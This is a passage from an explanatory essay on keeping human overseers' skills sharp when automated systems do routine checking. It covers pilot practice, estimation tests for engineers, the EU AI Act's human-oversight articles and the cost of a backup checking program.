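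Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Pilots who fly more may also be keener or more capable, so the study doesn't show how much the others would improve with practice.

Regulators also need to know whether people are practising. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but in 2016 government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often they did.

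Neither set of rules is aimed at the mistakes made at Melbourne and Paris, because a pilot could make three excellent landings every month and still accept a take-off weight 100 tonnes too low.

### What a practice rule for estimation could test

A rule for estimation could, like the reactor rules, require a minimum amount of practice, a regular test, and supervision for people who fall short. It should start from the errors that people must catch, because these determine how good their estimates need to be.

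In the earlier model, an engineer who sets her threshold at twice her scatter catches 90% of errors of about 3.3 times her scatter. A tenfold error is 1 on the logarithmic scale, so to catch 90% of tenfold errors she needs a scatter of about 0.3.

| Error she must catch 90% of the time | Scatter needed | How close about two-thirds of her estimates must be |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high or too low | 0.30 | Within a factor of 2 |
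| 2 times | 0.09 | Within a factor of 1.24 |
| 1.41 times (243 tonnes for 343) | 0.05 | Within a factor of 1.11 |

A firm could ask each engineer to write down 20 estimates a quarter before seeing the program's results, then compare them with figures that someone had checked. At two minutes each, the estimates would take 40 minutes a quarter, compared with a reactor operator's minimum of 56 hours. Twenty estimates would typically be enough to measure the spread of an engineer's estimates around the checked figures to within about 16%. That is precise enough to tell whether the engineer could catch tenfold errors or only much larger ones.

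This would test her reference values and arithmetic, but not whether she checks results without being asked. To test that, the firm would have to plant a few wrong results in her ordinary work, as LaCour and colleagues did with their calculators, and make sure nobody used those results. It would also have to count how many correct results she questioned, since someone who rejected everything would find every error.

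Tests that record only whether people find each error need many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong results and 100 correct ones would distinguish the middle organisation's skill from the much higher level needed to find 90% of errors. That test wouldn't reliably detect the organisation's loss of skill after a single period without practice. Firms could get more precise figures by combining results from many people or by waiting longer between tests. Repeated tests would also show how fast the skill fades, which had to be assumed in calculating the figure of 1.372.

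### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. As Gan and Gan summarise, Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

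When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation should confirm the current date for its system.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers are to stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage while an automated part of the system was unavailable. Suppose a company appoints an experienced recruiter to oversee software that ranks applicants. She is competent when she starts, but five years later she may have read few applications that the software hadn't already ranked. The articles don't require any equivalent of the reactor operator's seven shifts or annual test.

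A general law could hardly set the same number of practice hours for recruiters, doctors and engineers. But a regulator could ask each organisation which errors its overseers are supposed to catch and when it last tested those overseers without the software. A training certificate alone doesn't show that they can still catch the errors.

### When a second automated check costs less

Keeping a rarely used skill can cost more than buying another automated check. Suppose a firm has 40 engineers who each practise rough estimation for two hours a month, and their time costs £50 an hour. The practice costs £48,000 a year. If the firm's checking program is out of action for five days a year, that is £9,600 for each day of cover. A second program at £15,000 a year would cost less than a third as much as the practice.

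A second, separate checker might also work better than keeping staff in practice. In Gan and Gan's illustration, staff who use the best checker find 21.5% of errors when it fails. By the same formula, they would find about 84% if they then had a separate checker as good as the middle one. Staff who kept all their practice find 75.0% unaided. Even the weakest checker, used as the backup, would raise the 21.5% to about 53%.

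Gan and Gan accept this argument and say their model gives no general reason to maximise the human share of the work. They also suggest postponing decisions, suspending the service or bringing in outside experts. An architect's office can often wait two days for its software to come back, but a hospital can't stop giving drugs while it waits.

A second program helps only if it still works when the first one fails. If both run on the same cloud service, one fault can stop them both. Adding a second program would also give the firm even less reason to maintain people's checking skills. If each program were down 20% of the time and their failures were independent, both would be down 4% of the time. People would then have to catch the errors with less practice than they would have had with only one program.

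The balance depends on which skill the firm wants to preserve. An engineer needs years of experience to find a subtle mistake in a complex analysis, and two hours of practice a month may not maintain that ability. To catch tenfold errors, she only needs most of her estimates to be within a factor of 2, and she can practise by writing down a figure before she opens the program's results. If the same 40 engineers each spent 40 minutes a quarter on this, it would cost about £5,300 a year, so the firm could afford both the practice and the second program for less than half the cost of the original two hours a month.
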